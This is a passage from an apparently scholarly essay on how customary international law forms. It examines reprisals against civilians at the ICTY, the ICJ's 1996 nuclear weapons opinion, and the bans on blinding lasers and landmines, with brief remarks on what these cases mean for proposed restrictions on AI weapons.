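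Their evidence of legal belief was also weaker than the list suggests. In the North Sea case, the International Court of Justice gave little weight to the conduct of states that were applying a treaty they had joined, so ratifications of the Protocol are weak evidence of custom. Restraint in war is ambiguous too, since a government may spare enemy civilians for fear of losing allies or provoking worse attacks. The best evidence is that states under attack almost never claimed a right to retaliate against civilians, even though such a claim would have been useful to them.

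Kuhli and Günther, in *Judicial Lawmaking, Discourse Theory, and the ICTY on Belligerent Reprisals*, object to the kind of argument the judges used. They distinguish between a judge identifying a rule, by asking whether the international community already accepts it, and a legislature justifying a rule, by asking whether it would be a good one. In their view, the cruelty of reprisals and the greater usefulness of courts are reasons to adopt a ban but do not show that states had adopted one. They add that the argument about courts supported the tribunal's own role, and that the judges were deciding the duties of countries such as the United States and France, over which the tribunal would almost certainly have no jurisdiction.

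The tribunal also had less freedom to develop the law than many other courts. The UN Secretary-General wrote in 1993 that it should apply only rules "beyond any doubt part of customary law", because it would be sending people to prison. A ban that rested on scant practice and divided military manuals did not meet that standard. Greenwood, quoted by Kuhli and Günther, considered the judges' interpretation of the clause "unduly extensive".

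The judges denied that humanity and the public conscience were independent sources of law, because international practice contradicted the idea. Two paragraphs later, they relaxed the requirement of practice. Their defenders can argue that the two passages are consistent, because states must still believe in a rule for it to exist, and the clause only reduces how much practice must accompany that belief. But the judges cited no international practice to support this milder claim, though they had relied on it to reject the bolder one.

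The ban on reprisals against civilians may exist even if the judges argued for it badly. *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* concludes that the ban is "more likely than not" customary, although some states seem unconvinced. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was more cautious in its 2005 study of customary humanitarian law. According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC's rule bans reprisals against persons protected by the Geneva Conventions. For civilians in the combat zone, the ICRC saw only a trend toward a ban, because a few states still took the opposite view.

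### Martić and the judges who came after

Another ICTY case shows that the reasoning settled little. On 2 and 3 May 1995, Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs, ordered unguided rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed seven people and injured more than two hundred. In 1996 a trial chamber reviewing the indictment found that customary law prohibited reprisals against civilians in all circumstances; its decision is reproduced in the ICRC's *Rule 61 Decision*. The chamber derived the underlying ban on attacking civilians partly from the Martens Clause, and the Kupreškić judgment later cited the decision in support.

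When Martić finally stood trial, his lawyers argued that the shelling was a lawful reprisal for a Croatian offensive. If custom banned all reprisals against civilians, the judges could have rejected this argument in one sentence. Instead, their 2007 judgment set out the conditions for a lawful reprisal and tested the shelling against them. The attacker must have tried every other means and given a formal warning, the order must come from the highest political or military level, and the response must be proportionate. The reprisal must also respect the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, which the judges took to require protecting civilians "to the extent possible". The shelling did not meet the conditions because peace talks were still going on and nobody had warned Croatia.

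The appeal judges upheld this finding in 2008. IRMCT's *Reprisal*, a case-law summary by the body that took over the tribunal's remaining work, shows that the trial judges cited the Kupreškić paragraph listing the limits on otherwise lawful reprisals, not the one in which the Kupreškić judges found a ban. The appeal judges called the prohibition on attacking civilians absolute, but they were answering a separate argument about self-defense. The tribunal never expressly rejected the Kupreškić approach to custom, but a later chamber faced with a real claim of reprisal decided the case without it.

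The judgment had more influence outside the tribunal. When Germany wrote a code of international crimes, the official commentary expressed doubt that the Protocol's articles on reprisals had been custom before Kupreškić, but said they might have become custom because of it. The legislature left the question to the courts. Meron had predicted something like this in 1987, when he criticized the International Court of Justice for declaring a rule customary with almost no discussion of the evidence. He expected lawyers would eventually stop asking whether a rule reflected custom and would cite the judgments declaring it customary. A court that declares a rule customary before state practice supports it can therefore help create the acceptance it claimed to find, provided that governments do not object.

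### Theories that ask for less practice

The idea that conviction can make up for thin practice predates Kupreškić. Bin Cheng, a specialist in air and space law, proposed its most radical version in a 1965 article about General Assembly resolutions on outer space. Cheng argued that practice is only evidence of what states accept as law, so a rule can arise at once, as "instant" custom, if their acceptance is clear. Space was a favorable case for the theory because there was hardly any older practice to overturn. The United States and the Soviet Union were also the only countries launching their own satellites when the Assembly adopted the main resolution in 1963, and both supported it. A resolution against a use of AI would fail Cheng's test if the countries developing that use voted against the resolution, because their acceptance would be missing.

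Frederic Kirgis suggested in 1987 that custom works on a sliding scale. Where practice is frequent and consistent, a court needs little separate proof that states believe they are legally bound. Where practice is thin, a clear belief can make up for it, and courts will accept this more readily the more destabilizing or morally distasteful the conduct is. The scale describes the ICTY judges' reasoning about reprisals quite well, but it does not justify their conclusion. Strong belief can compensate for weak practice only if states hold it, and several military powers openly did not. The scale also makes a judge's moral view of the conduct part of the test, which Scott and Marshall had tried to avoid.

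In 2001, Anthea Roberts tried to reconcile two kinds of custom. Traditional custom comes from what states do, while modern custom, which is common in human rights, comes mostly from what they declare in treaties and resolutions. Roberts proposed that judges first identify the possible rules that fit both the practice and the statements reasonably well, and then choose the most morally attractive one. This method is open about the role of morality and still uses practice as a limit. But judges can disagree about what fits reasonably well. If governments condemn a weapon but keep buying it, whether a judge finds a ban will depend on whether they give more weight to the statements or the purchases.

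Antonio Cassese, who presided over the Kupreškić trial, defended a narrower exception in an article on the clause published the same year. He thought Martens had introduced the clause largely as a diplomatic device, and he did not regard humanity and conscience as new sources of law. But he argued that, in humanitarian law alone, courts could now require less state practice and give more weight to legal conviction. One good reason to treat war differently is that waiting for practice to build up can mean waiting for a weapon to kill people. But states also guard their freedom most closely in war, and a rule they never accepted is unlikely to restrain them.

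According to Mantilla, Cassese turned to custom after advising his government in the negotiations that produced the 1977 Protocols. In 1979 he urged legal scholars to promote interpretations that would strengthen the Protocols' humanitarian purpose. Cryer (2012), in *International criminal tribunals and the sources of law*, attributes the relevant parts of several panel judgments to Cassese personally. Cassese later recalled that, during discussions about the International Criminal Court, people had feared a "Cassese approach" in which judges overdid it. *Approaching Custom Identification as a Conflict Avoidance Technique* (2018) explains Kupreškić more sympathetically. On its account, the judges relaxed the test to bring the law of war and human rights law together.

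Meron was also an adviser in the 1970s and later a judge, but he gave the clause a smaller role. In his 2000 article, he thought it could help a court go further where a humane result already had some legal basis. Except in extreme cases, he did not think that humanity and conscience could outlaw a weapon or method of war by themselves, least of all when states disagreed about it. His view is close to the interpretive reading and fits the cases better than Cassese's theory does.

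In 2013 Michael Scharf argued that some rules form unusually fast during periods of fundamental change, which he called "Grotian moments" after the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius. His examples include the Nuremberg trials, the law of outer space and coastal states' rights over the continental shelf after an American proclamation of 1945. His theory is closer to the ordinary test than the others are, because it still requires state practice and legal belief, and the North Sea judges had already accepted that a rule can form in a short time. But in these examples leading powers were promoting the new rule. Rapid technical change may make states more willing to accept new law on AI, but they would still have to accept it.

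In the commentary to its 2018 conclusions, the International Law Commission observed that writers had from time to time proposed such approaches, emphasizing one element of custom over the other or dropping one altogether, but that neither states nor the case law had adopted these theories. Kupreškić is an exception, but the Martić trial judges said nothing about its method, which supports the Commission's view. The Commission applies the same two elements in every field, including humanitarian law.

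Courts can weigh the evidence differently for different kinds of rules, and for a prohibition, states' reasons for holding back are likely to matter most. The ban on reprisals might pass that test without the Martens Clause, because states hardly ever claimed a right to reprisals during half a century of fighting. A proposed ban on an AI system has no comparable record, and if some governments already use the system, their conduct counts against the ban.

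## Nuclear weapons at the International Court of Justice

In Kupreškić, the judges let strong conviction make up for limited state practice. Four years earlier, the International Court of Justice had faced a case in which strong conviction conflicted with extensive state practice. The UN General Assembly had repeatedly voted to condemn the use of nuclear weapons, and campaigners sent the judges millions of signed statements calling the weapons wrong. But the strongest military powers had based their defense on being ready to use them. The case was a request for an advisory opinion, which is legal advice to a UN body. It does not bind states, but lawyers treat it as an authoritative account of the law.

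### The campaign and its signatures

The idea came from Harold Evans, a retired New Zealand judge who in March 1987 delivered open letters asking the prime ministers of New Zealand and Australia to seek an opinion from the Court. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 Years Later* (2026), a history by an international physicians' group that took part, Evans and his allies had noticed that the General Assembly can ask for an opinion without going through the Security Council, where five nuclear powers have a veto. Yorkshire CND, a British disarmament group, says this discovery helped start the campaign. In 1992 the physicians' group joined an association of lawyers and the International Peace Bureau to found the World Court Project, which lobbied governments to put the question to the Court.

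The World Health Organization was the first to ask the Court about nuclear weapons, in 1993, but the Court later ruled that the subject was outside the agency's competence. In the UN General Assembly, Indonesia introduced a request on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, then withdrew it and brought it back a year later. France tried to prevent a vote and lost by 68 to 58. On 15 December 1994 the Assembly voted by 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was permitted "in any circumstance". The UK government complained in its *Statement of the Government of the United Kingdom* (1995) that the request resulted from a sustained campaign by private groups, and that these groups claimed to have prepared several governments' submissions on the health agency's question.

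George Farebrother, a retired history teacher in Britain, had the idea of collecting "declarations of public conscience", a name he took from the Martens Clause. *Appeal against nuclear weapons*, in the Australian newspaper Green Left, printed one version of the form. Signers declared a conscientious belief "that nuclear weapons are morally wrong" and supported the request to the Court, but did not say that the weapons were illegal. The declarations were therefore evidence of private people's moral convictions, which have no direct weight in the ordinary test for customary law. They could matter legally only if the Martens Clause gave public conscience some force of its own.

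Campaigners have published very different totals for the signatures presented to the Court. *The World Court Project*, a page by New Zealand campaigners, gives nearly four million. Salisbury CND's *Invitation to endorse Nuclear Taboo* gives both more than six million and more than four million. The best evidence is in Judge Christopher Weeramantry's dissent from the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). He reported that the Court had received nearly two million signatures from around 25 countries. Its archivist estimated more than three million after including shipments that the building could not hold, and compared making a precise count to counting the stars. One Japanese group said it had deposited 1,564,954 signatures and stored another 1,757,757 in a warehouse in The Hague. A European source counted 3,691,899 in all. The total was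 therefore probably between three and four million.

Nine in ten of these signatures came from Japan, by the European count. But the Japanese government did not ask the Court to declare nuclear weapons illegal. Peace and Health Blog reports that officials told the mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who spoke during Japan's time at the hearings, to avoid the word "illegality". The mayors used it anyway, and the government distanced itself from their statements. Public feeling was strongest in Japan, the one country that had suffered nuclear attack, but it did not become the government's official position, which is what counts toward custom.

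### Fifty years without use

The Court heard 22 states in the autumn of 1995. Those that considered nuclear weapons illegal argued that nobody had used one in war since 1945, and that such long restraint showed that even the nuclear powers believed the law forbade their use. The nuclear powers replied that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defense, and that the circumstances that might justify it had fortunately not arisen. The US government's *Written Statement of Government of the United States of America* (1995) argued that restraint for "humanitarian, political or military reasons" could not create customary law, and that states would not have paid for these weapons if they had thought all use unlawful.

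The judges declined to rule on deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. They noted only that a number of states had followed it for most of the Cold War and still did. The Court could not find that fifty years of non-use expressed a legal belief, because states were "profoundly divided" on the question. That restraint therefore did not establish a customary ban. Under the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, restraint creates customary law only if states hold back because they feel a duty to do so.

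Judge Shi Jiuyong objected to the weight the Court gave to deterrence. The United Nations' summary of the case, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), records his view that deterrence was a political instrument with no legal value in forming custom. He also warned against giving extra weight to a small group of states because they were powerful. That warning was fair, but the Court could consider deterrence without treating it as a source of law, because the policy was evidence of why states had not used the weapons.

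The two sides also disagreed about what to infer from treaties. Some treaties kept nuclear weapons out of regions such as Latin America and the South Pacific. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 tried to stop the weapons spreading beyond five recognized nuclear powers and committed its parties to negotiate disarmament. Opponents saw a general ban emerging from these agreements. American lawyers replied that regional bans would make no sense if a worldwide ban already existed. The judges thought the treaties might foreshadow a general prohibition but did not amount to one. Nuclear powers had joined some of these treaties while reserving the right to use their weapons in some circumstances, and neither the parties to the two regional treaties nor the Security Council had objected.

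### The General Assembly votes

The Assembly first declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal in 1961. It called such use a direct violation of the UN Charter, contrary to international law and the laws of humanity. It repeated the condemnation often, and the UK government gave the Court the voting figures for nine of these resolutions, including the following:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
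|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 55 | 20 | 26 |
| 1972 | 73 | 4 | 46 |
| 1978 | 103 | 18 | 18 |
| 1981 | 121 | 19 | 6 |
| 1990 | 125 | 17 | 10 |
| 1993 | 120 | 23 | 24 |

The Soviet Union voted for the 1961 resolution and sponsored the one in 1972, but it kept its arsenal and continued to treat use in self-defense as lawful. Britain, France and the United States voted against the 1961 text and abstained in 1972.

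States that considered the weapons illegal argued that the negative votes did not matter, because the Assembly was only applying the existing customary laws of war to a new weapon, and a state could not cancel those laws by voting no. British lawyers replied that many of the states voting yes did not think they were stating existing law, since the same resolutions asked governments to consider or conclude a treaty banning use. American lawyers similarly argued that the Assembly would not have needed to urge nuclear powers not to strike first, as it did in resolutions of the 1980s, if every use was already illegal.

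The judges accepted that a series of resolutions can show a legal belief developing. These resolutions had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, so they showed "deep concern" but did not prove opinio juris. The judges also saw evidence against the states' argument that the resolutions reflected existing law, because in 1961 the Assembly had derived the illegality of nuclear weapons from general rules, which suggested that it knew of no specific rule to cite.

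The judges gave the votes some weight. They wrote that the emergence of a specific ban was "hampered by the continuing tensions between the nascent opinio juris" and the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence". "Nascent" meant that a legal belief was forming but was not yet general. The Court held, by eleven votes to three, that neither custom nor treaty law contained a comprehensive and universal ban on nuclear weapons as such. It held unanimously that neither specifically authorized their use.

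John McNeill, a Pentagon lawyer who had argued the American case, drew a stricter lesson in *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases* (1997), writing that state practice, "not rhetoric", decides whether opinio juris exists. This goes further than the judges, who treated the resolutions as relevant evidence and explained why they were not enough. But he was right that yearly majority votes for the resolutions could not outweigh what the nuclear powers and their allies were doing.

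### The Martens Clause and the tied vote

The Court then asked whether the general laws of war made every use of nuclear weapons illegal. These laws forbid attacking civilians, using weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, and causing soldiers unnecessary suffering. The judges called the Martens Clause an effective way to address rapid changes in military technology, said it was already customary law before 1977, and cited it as confirmation that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons.

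None of this decided anything the main parties disputed, since Britain, Russia and the United States had all told the Court that the law of armed conflict covered nuclear weapons. The judges gave the clause the modest role that Britain had conceded. They did not say whether it could prohibit a weapon by itself, ask what the public conscience required, or rely on the signatures.

The judges found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the laws of war but could not be certain that every possible use would break them. British lawyers had given the example of a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas. The Court did not find this example persuasive, because no state had explained exactly when such a limited use would be justified or whether it would escalate. The judges also considered each state's right to survival and the policy of deterrence.

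The judges held a single vote on a conclusion with two parts. Threatening or using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but the Court could not "conclude definitively" whether it would be lawful or unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival was at stake. With one of the Court's fifteen seats vacant, the judges split seven to seven, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, broke the tie with a casting vote in favour.

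- **For:** Bedjaoui, Ranjeva, Herczegh, Shi, Fleischhauer, Vereshchetin and Ferrari Bravo.
- **Against:** Schwebel, Oda, Guillaume, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry, Koroma and Higgins.

The judges who voted against had different reasons, so the tie did not mean that half the court thought nuclear weapons lawful. Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma wanted a complete ban. Guillaume believed that the law could not deny a state its last means of survival, and Schwebel also thought that some uses were lawful. Oda had opposed answering the request at all.

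Bedjaoui warned against reading the second part as leaving open the possibility of lawful use. Abolition Forum's *Nuclear Weapons* quotes the British response that the opinion required no change in deterrence policy. Peace and Health Blog sees the Court's wording as an influence on Russia's 2014 military doctrine, which allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the state's existence. The doctrine also allowed a nuclear response to any use of weapons of mass destruction against Russia or its allies.

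### Two judges who relied on conscience

Judge Shahabuddeen rejected the British, Russian and American arguments that the Martens Clause adds no ban of its own. He believed the clause set a standard, so the Court only had to find, as a matter of fact, what the public conscience required. It did not need to look for an opinio juris against each new weapon. States' views were still the main evidence, but of what they found acceptable rather than what they believed the law to be.

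This change makes a ban much easier to prove. A government that votes to condemn a weapon as inhumane shows its conscience even if it believes the weapon is still legal. Shahabuddeen cited the Assembly's first resolution, adopted unanimously in 1946, which sought to eliminate atomic weapons from national arsenals. He also cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a 1983 resolution condemning nuclear war as contrary to human conscience. He thought states could not consistently regard nuclear weapons as intolerable after disarmament but acceptable until then.

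His method also addressed the objection that the judges could not foresee the effects of every possible attack. They could find that any use carried serious risks of escalation and of harm to neutral countries, and then ask whether the public conscience accepted those risks. He argued that this would not let judges turn public opinion into law, because states had adopted the clause themselves.

The evidence for this argument is weak. A state can want to eliminate a weapon and still keep it until its rivals give theirs up, which was the nuclear powers' stated position. The 1983 resolution was also not unanimous, though Shahabuddeen thought a divided vote could still show the state of the world's conscience.

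Weeramantry went further and considered the opinions of people as well as governments, citing the signatures and the protests by churches, trade unions, professional bodies and students. He accepted that it may sometimes be hard to tell whether a sentiment is shared widely enough, but saw no such doubt about nuclear weapons. He suggested asking an average citizen of any country whether it is lawful in war to cause cancers in an enemy population or deformities in its unborn children.

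Most people would presumably answer no to Weeramantry's questions, but the questions describe the worst effects of the weapons and omit the cases that divided the Court. A citizen who rejects poisoning a neighboring country might still accept a threat of retaliation that prevents an invasion. Weeramantry's argument from existing principles is stronger. He wrote that if someone invented a ray that burned every living thing within a hundred miles, nobody would think it lawful just because no treaty banned it. This example does not depend on measuring public opinion, because such a ray could not spare civilians and would break rules that all states already accept.

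The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued Pakistan and other nuclear powers for failing to negotiate disarmament. In 2016 the Court held that it had no jurisdiction over the case against Pakistan, because the islands had not shown that a legal dispute existed. The argument that conscience can create legal duties again appeared in a dissent. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* (Cançado Trindade, 2016) traced opinio juris through decades of UN resolutions and argued that it comes from human conscience, which stands above the will of states.

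### The 2017 treaty and the states that rejected it

In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing nuclear weapons, using them or threatening to use them. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. The treaty came into force in 2021, and more than seventy states have joined. Its preamble follows the Court's 1996 language but drops the word "generally" and the exception for a state's survival. It also calls any use abhorrent to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

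The United States, Britain and France replied on the day of adoption that they would never join the treaty and would not accept any claim that it reflected customary law or contributed to its development. Russia and China joined them in a similar statement in 2018, and India and Pakistan have taken the same position on customary law.

The governments drafted these statements with customary law in mind. The statements would help each government claim to be a persistent objector. They also help prevent the rule from forming at all, since around forty states either have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's. The conduct of the treaty's members does little to offset this, because most never had nuclear weapons and are now doing what the treaty already requires of them. South Africa, which dismantled its own bombs, and Kazakhstan, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, are better evidence,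 but they are only two states.

How much the rejection matters also depends on which states count as specially affected. American lawyers argued in 1995 that custom could not form over the objection of the nuclear powers, because their interests were the most affected. Weeramantry replied that if a state's nuclear test spread radiation into its neighbors, it would be strange for that state to claim to be the one most affected. Shahabuddeen thought that all states were equally affected by a weapon that could destroy them all. The Court did not settle the point in its discussion of custom. The dissenters' view is more convincing, but it only removes the nuclear powers' special veto. Objections from those powers and their allies would still show that a ban is not generally accepted.

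Shahabuddeen avoided this obstacle by asking what the law was just before the first atomic bomb. If the laws of war already forbade the bomb's effects, the nuclear powers would need a new customary rule allowing them, and opposition from most other states would have stopped that rule from forming. On this view, the nuclear powers' objections since 1945 came too late. The Court accepted that the old rules cover nuclear weapons but could not agree that they forbid every use. The joint rejection of the treaty therefore hinders a new customary ban on nuclear weapons as such, but the older rules that make their use generally unlawful still bind the states that rejected it.

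## Blinding lasers and landmines

The General Assembly voted against nuclear weapons, but several powers had built their defense on them. Blinding lasers were easier to ban because no army had come to depend on them. In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind soldiers permanently, and campaigners against autonomous weapons, including Human Rights Watch, now cite that ban as a precedent.

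### From science fiction to a protocol

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973 (Arkin 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference, which governments attend, to declare that using lasers against people was illegal because it caused unnecessary suffering. Louise Doswald-Beck, who was a senior lawyer at the ICRC and took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few interested states opposed the text and most others thought such weapons were science fiction.

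The US Army's chief lawyer defended blinding lasers in a memorandum of 29 September 1988, reprinted in ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). Because soldiers may lawfully kill an enemy, Army lawyers thought laser injuries should be compared with the wounds that bullets, shells and mines already cause. Those weapons also blind people and kill more often, so in the lawyers' view lasers were more humane. American disability tables rated blindness as no worse than other permanent disabilities. The lawyers also thought a ban would be inconsistent, because a laser aimed at a tank could still lawfully blind a soldier riding on it, while aiming one at a soldier walking ten meters away would be illegal.

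The lawyers also argued that states had accepted blinding lasers as legal, because proposals to regulate them had failed for fifteen years and nobody would need a new rule against something already forbidden. But if most governments did not believe the weapons were real, their lack of interest is weak evidence of what they accepted as law.

The ICRC held four expert meetings on blinding lasers. In June 1989 weapons specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers discussed whether anyone was likely to make the lasers in quantity and whether they would really blind people. A smaller group studied the technology and medical effects in mid-1990. In November 1990 doctors compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of regulation argued that being blind was better than being dead. In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, joined six of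 the scientists to discuss the law. They disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding by laser, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule. They suggested adding one to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which states can attach new protocols. The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons in November 2026 was a meeting of the CCW's parties.

Public anger about landmines led governments to call a conference to review the CCW, and persistent Swedish pressure left room on the agenda for lasers. The ICRC also campaigned against blinding lasers, issuing a brochure in September 1994 whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. It won support from the World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and veterans' groups. By January 1995 twenty-five countries favored a protocol on blinding lasers, and only the United States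 opposed one. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

That year the ICRC also asserted that blinding as a method of warfare was already illegal. According to *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons* (Carnahan, 1996), it had never before publicly denounced a specific method of warfare as a violation of international law. Burrus Carnahan, who had coordinated the 1988 memorandum for the Air Force, thought the ICRC was wrong. He argued that the law forbids suffering, however extreme, only when it is unnecessary compared with the weapon's military advantage.

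In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programs that could blind people, many of them previously unknown to the public. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which attached to an M16 rifle and could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress urged Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit the deliberate use of lasers to blind. On 31 August the Army signed a $16.8 million contract for the first of the rifle lasers. The next day Perry reversed American policy, prohibiting "lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supporting negotiations for a ban.

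The review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995 and adopted Protocol IV by consensus on 13 October. The protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons designed, at least in part, to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. States may not transfer such weapons and must take feasible precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people with other lasers. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, and the conference dropped the idea.

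Much of the wording followed Perry's statement. The protocol exempts incidental blinding by legitimate systems, including those aimed at optical equipment. But a laser aimed at binoculars does not damage them, and they concentrate the beam on the eye behind them. Campaigners at Vienna said that exempting such lasers amounted to not regulating blinding weapons at all. Doswald-Beck read the exemption more narrowly, arguing that it does not cover blinding someone through binoculars because that is direct and deliberate.

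Doswald-Beck described the protocol as the first ban on a weapon before its use in battle since 1868, when states renounced small exploding bullets. That may be slightly overstated, because Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published just before the conference, quoted an American military intelligence assessment that lasers had probably injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq war.

### Revulsion and military interest

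Revulsion kept the subject under discussion, but it was not enough to persuade governments in 1973 or 1986. In 1995, governments learned that the weapons were real, American politicians took up the cause, and the Pentagon had to decide whether it needed them. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon policy official, gave both moral and military reasons for the reversal, saying that blinding, "whether legal or not", made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

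The record supports the second reason. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. It had sent two types to the Gulf War but did not use them. Human Rights Watch interviewed people who worked on the programs and concluded that lasers would add little on a battlefield full of long-range guided weapons. In smaller operations, their size, weight, cost and unreliability were drawbacks. The group wanted a ban, so it had reason to play down the weapons' value. But Jack Nix, a general who supported the programs, also complained that they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars without getting a weapon into service.

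By 1992 the US Army, the Marine Corps and the special operations command had all set requirements for small, light laser systems. They valued rangefinding and targeting lasers even more, and Perry called lasers "absolutely vital". The protocol did not restrict these uses and allowed lasers that attack optical equipment, so its supporters could condemn blinding without giving up much that armies wanted.

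Governments also feared for their own soldiers. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair in the Philippines, and its sales leaflet described the laser as a way to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. According to Doswald-Beck, this ended the indifference of many ministries. When the Pentagon canceled the rifle laser that October, its spokesman spoke of stopping the proliferation of "a new and dangerous weapon". As with the fishing boats, humane feeling coincided with self-interest, because each country expected to benefit if the others held back.

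The low military value of blinding lasers also helped the legal case against them. If Carnahan's test is right, whether an injury is lawful may depend on how much military advantage the weapon brings. A laser that won battles would have been just as horrible to its victims but much harder to outlaw as a cause of unnecessary suffering.

### Rule 86 and states outside the protocol

The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998 and has 109 parties, according to the United Nations treaty status list *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. The ICRC believes that customary law also binds the roughly eighty countries that have not joined. In 1995 governments asked it to report on the customary rules of war, and ten years later it published a study with 161 rules and a large collection of evidence.

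Rule 86 of the study repeats the protocol's ban on using laser weapons designed to blind. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) say in *Blinding Laser Weapons (Rule 86)* that the rule applies in both international and civil wars. They admit that the protocol was recent, but argue that the circumstances of its adoption and later developments show custom "developing as a result of the negotiation and adoption of a treaty". They quote the North Sea judges' standard for when a treaty rule can become custom within a short time.

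There is little state practice to examine. Most countries have never had a blinding laser, so their failure to use one is no evidence of a duty to abstain. Human Rights Watch named only eight countries with reported research programs: the United States, France, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Germany. The study counted states developing such lasers as specially affected, which makes their conduct decisive.

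The American evidence is the strongest. On 5 October 1995, a week before the conference adopted the protocol, the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop its rifle laser program, which it had already paid for. The United States did not become a party until 2009, so it held back for more than thirteen years without a treaty duty to do so. Elsewhere, Doswald-Beck saw signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from the market. A British minister had told Parliament in January 1995 that Britain had no plans to develop a laser for permanently blinding people. Other countries with research programs joined the protocol within a few years. Their restraint since then is weaker evidence, because they may be keeping their treaty promise.

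Proof of legal belief is harder to find. Perry announced a departmental policy, and Lodal expressly set aside the question of legality. In their final declaration at Vienna, the parties to the CCW stated their "desire" that all states respect the protocol's main rules until it came into force. If they had thought custom already required this, they could have said so. The consensus is better evidence, and several delegations said they understood the protocol as a ban on blinding as a method of warfare. But agreeing to the text of a treaty shows mainly that a government is willing to have the rule in a treaty. In 1969 the International Court of Justice required more than that from Denmark and the Netherlands as proof of custom.

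The case for Rule 86 therefore rests on consistent restraint by a few important states and on how little interest governments have shown in defending a right to blind. A court might accept this if a country outside the protocol used a blinding laser, but it would have to infer from little evidence that states considered themselves legally bound. The older rule against unnecessary suffering would be a safer basis, since even Carnahan accepts that it binds every state. The court would then have to decide whether the injury was excessive, which the experts disagreed about in 1991.

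### The quarrel over the study

In November 2006 John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, and William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, sent the ICRC a letter about the study's method. They accepted the two-element test but disputed the evidence. They thought the editors had relied too much on documents such as military manuals and UN resolutions and not enough on what armies did in war. They also thought the study gave too much weight to statements by campaign groups and the ICRC itself, and too little to the practice of specially affected states.

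Bellinger and Haynes objected above all to how the study handled opinio juris. Its introduction states that dense enough practice generally contains the legal belief, so the belief usually does not need separate proof. They replied that a government may put a rule in its military manual for policy reasons. They examined four rules in detail, including one on exploding bullets, but not Rule 86.

Jean-Marie Henckaerts replied for the ICRC in 2007. He argued that military manuals and other official statements are themselves state practice, and that the editors had also considered conduct in war. He said they had listed statements by the ICRC and private groups but had not needed them to establish the rules. The International Law Commission's conclusions later supported Henckaerts on manuals and the Americans on legal belief.

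The dispute matters for blinding lasers because almost all the evidence consists of statements. Battlefield conduct can show only that armies have not used the weapons. Their reasons for not using them appear in press statements, parliamentary answers and conference records. The American complaint about specially affected states is weaker here because the United States was the most important of them and had changed its own policy.

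The study gained influence despite the objections. Marko Milanovic and Sandesh Sivakumaran examined how governments, courts and other bodies had used it, and linked its authority to that use. In 2022 they predicted that its authority would probably keep growing. Rule 86 could become settled law through repeated citation, much as Meron had predicted for rules that courts declare customary. If governments keep citing the rule as law without objection, they will supply the evidence of legal belief that was missing in 1995.

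### The treaty against landmines

The Vienna conference met to address landmines but ended in deadlock on them. President Clinton had warned in February 1995 that time spent on lasers would distract from mines, but the conference's only success was on lasers. Armies had used antipersonnel mines for more than a century, and the countries that used them most could block any ban that required consensus. Later sessions produced only modest new limits.

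The campaigners then pursued a ban outside the CCW, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes. At the end of an Ottawa conference in October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. A group of small and middle-sized powers worked with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, which took effect in March 1999. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, and cannot make reservations. Greenwood, in *The Law of Weaponry*, counts the laser and landmine treaties as part of a burst of activity unmatched since the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907.

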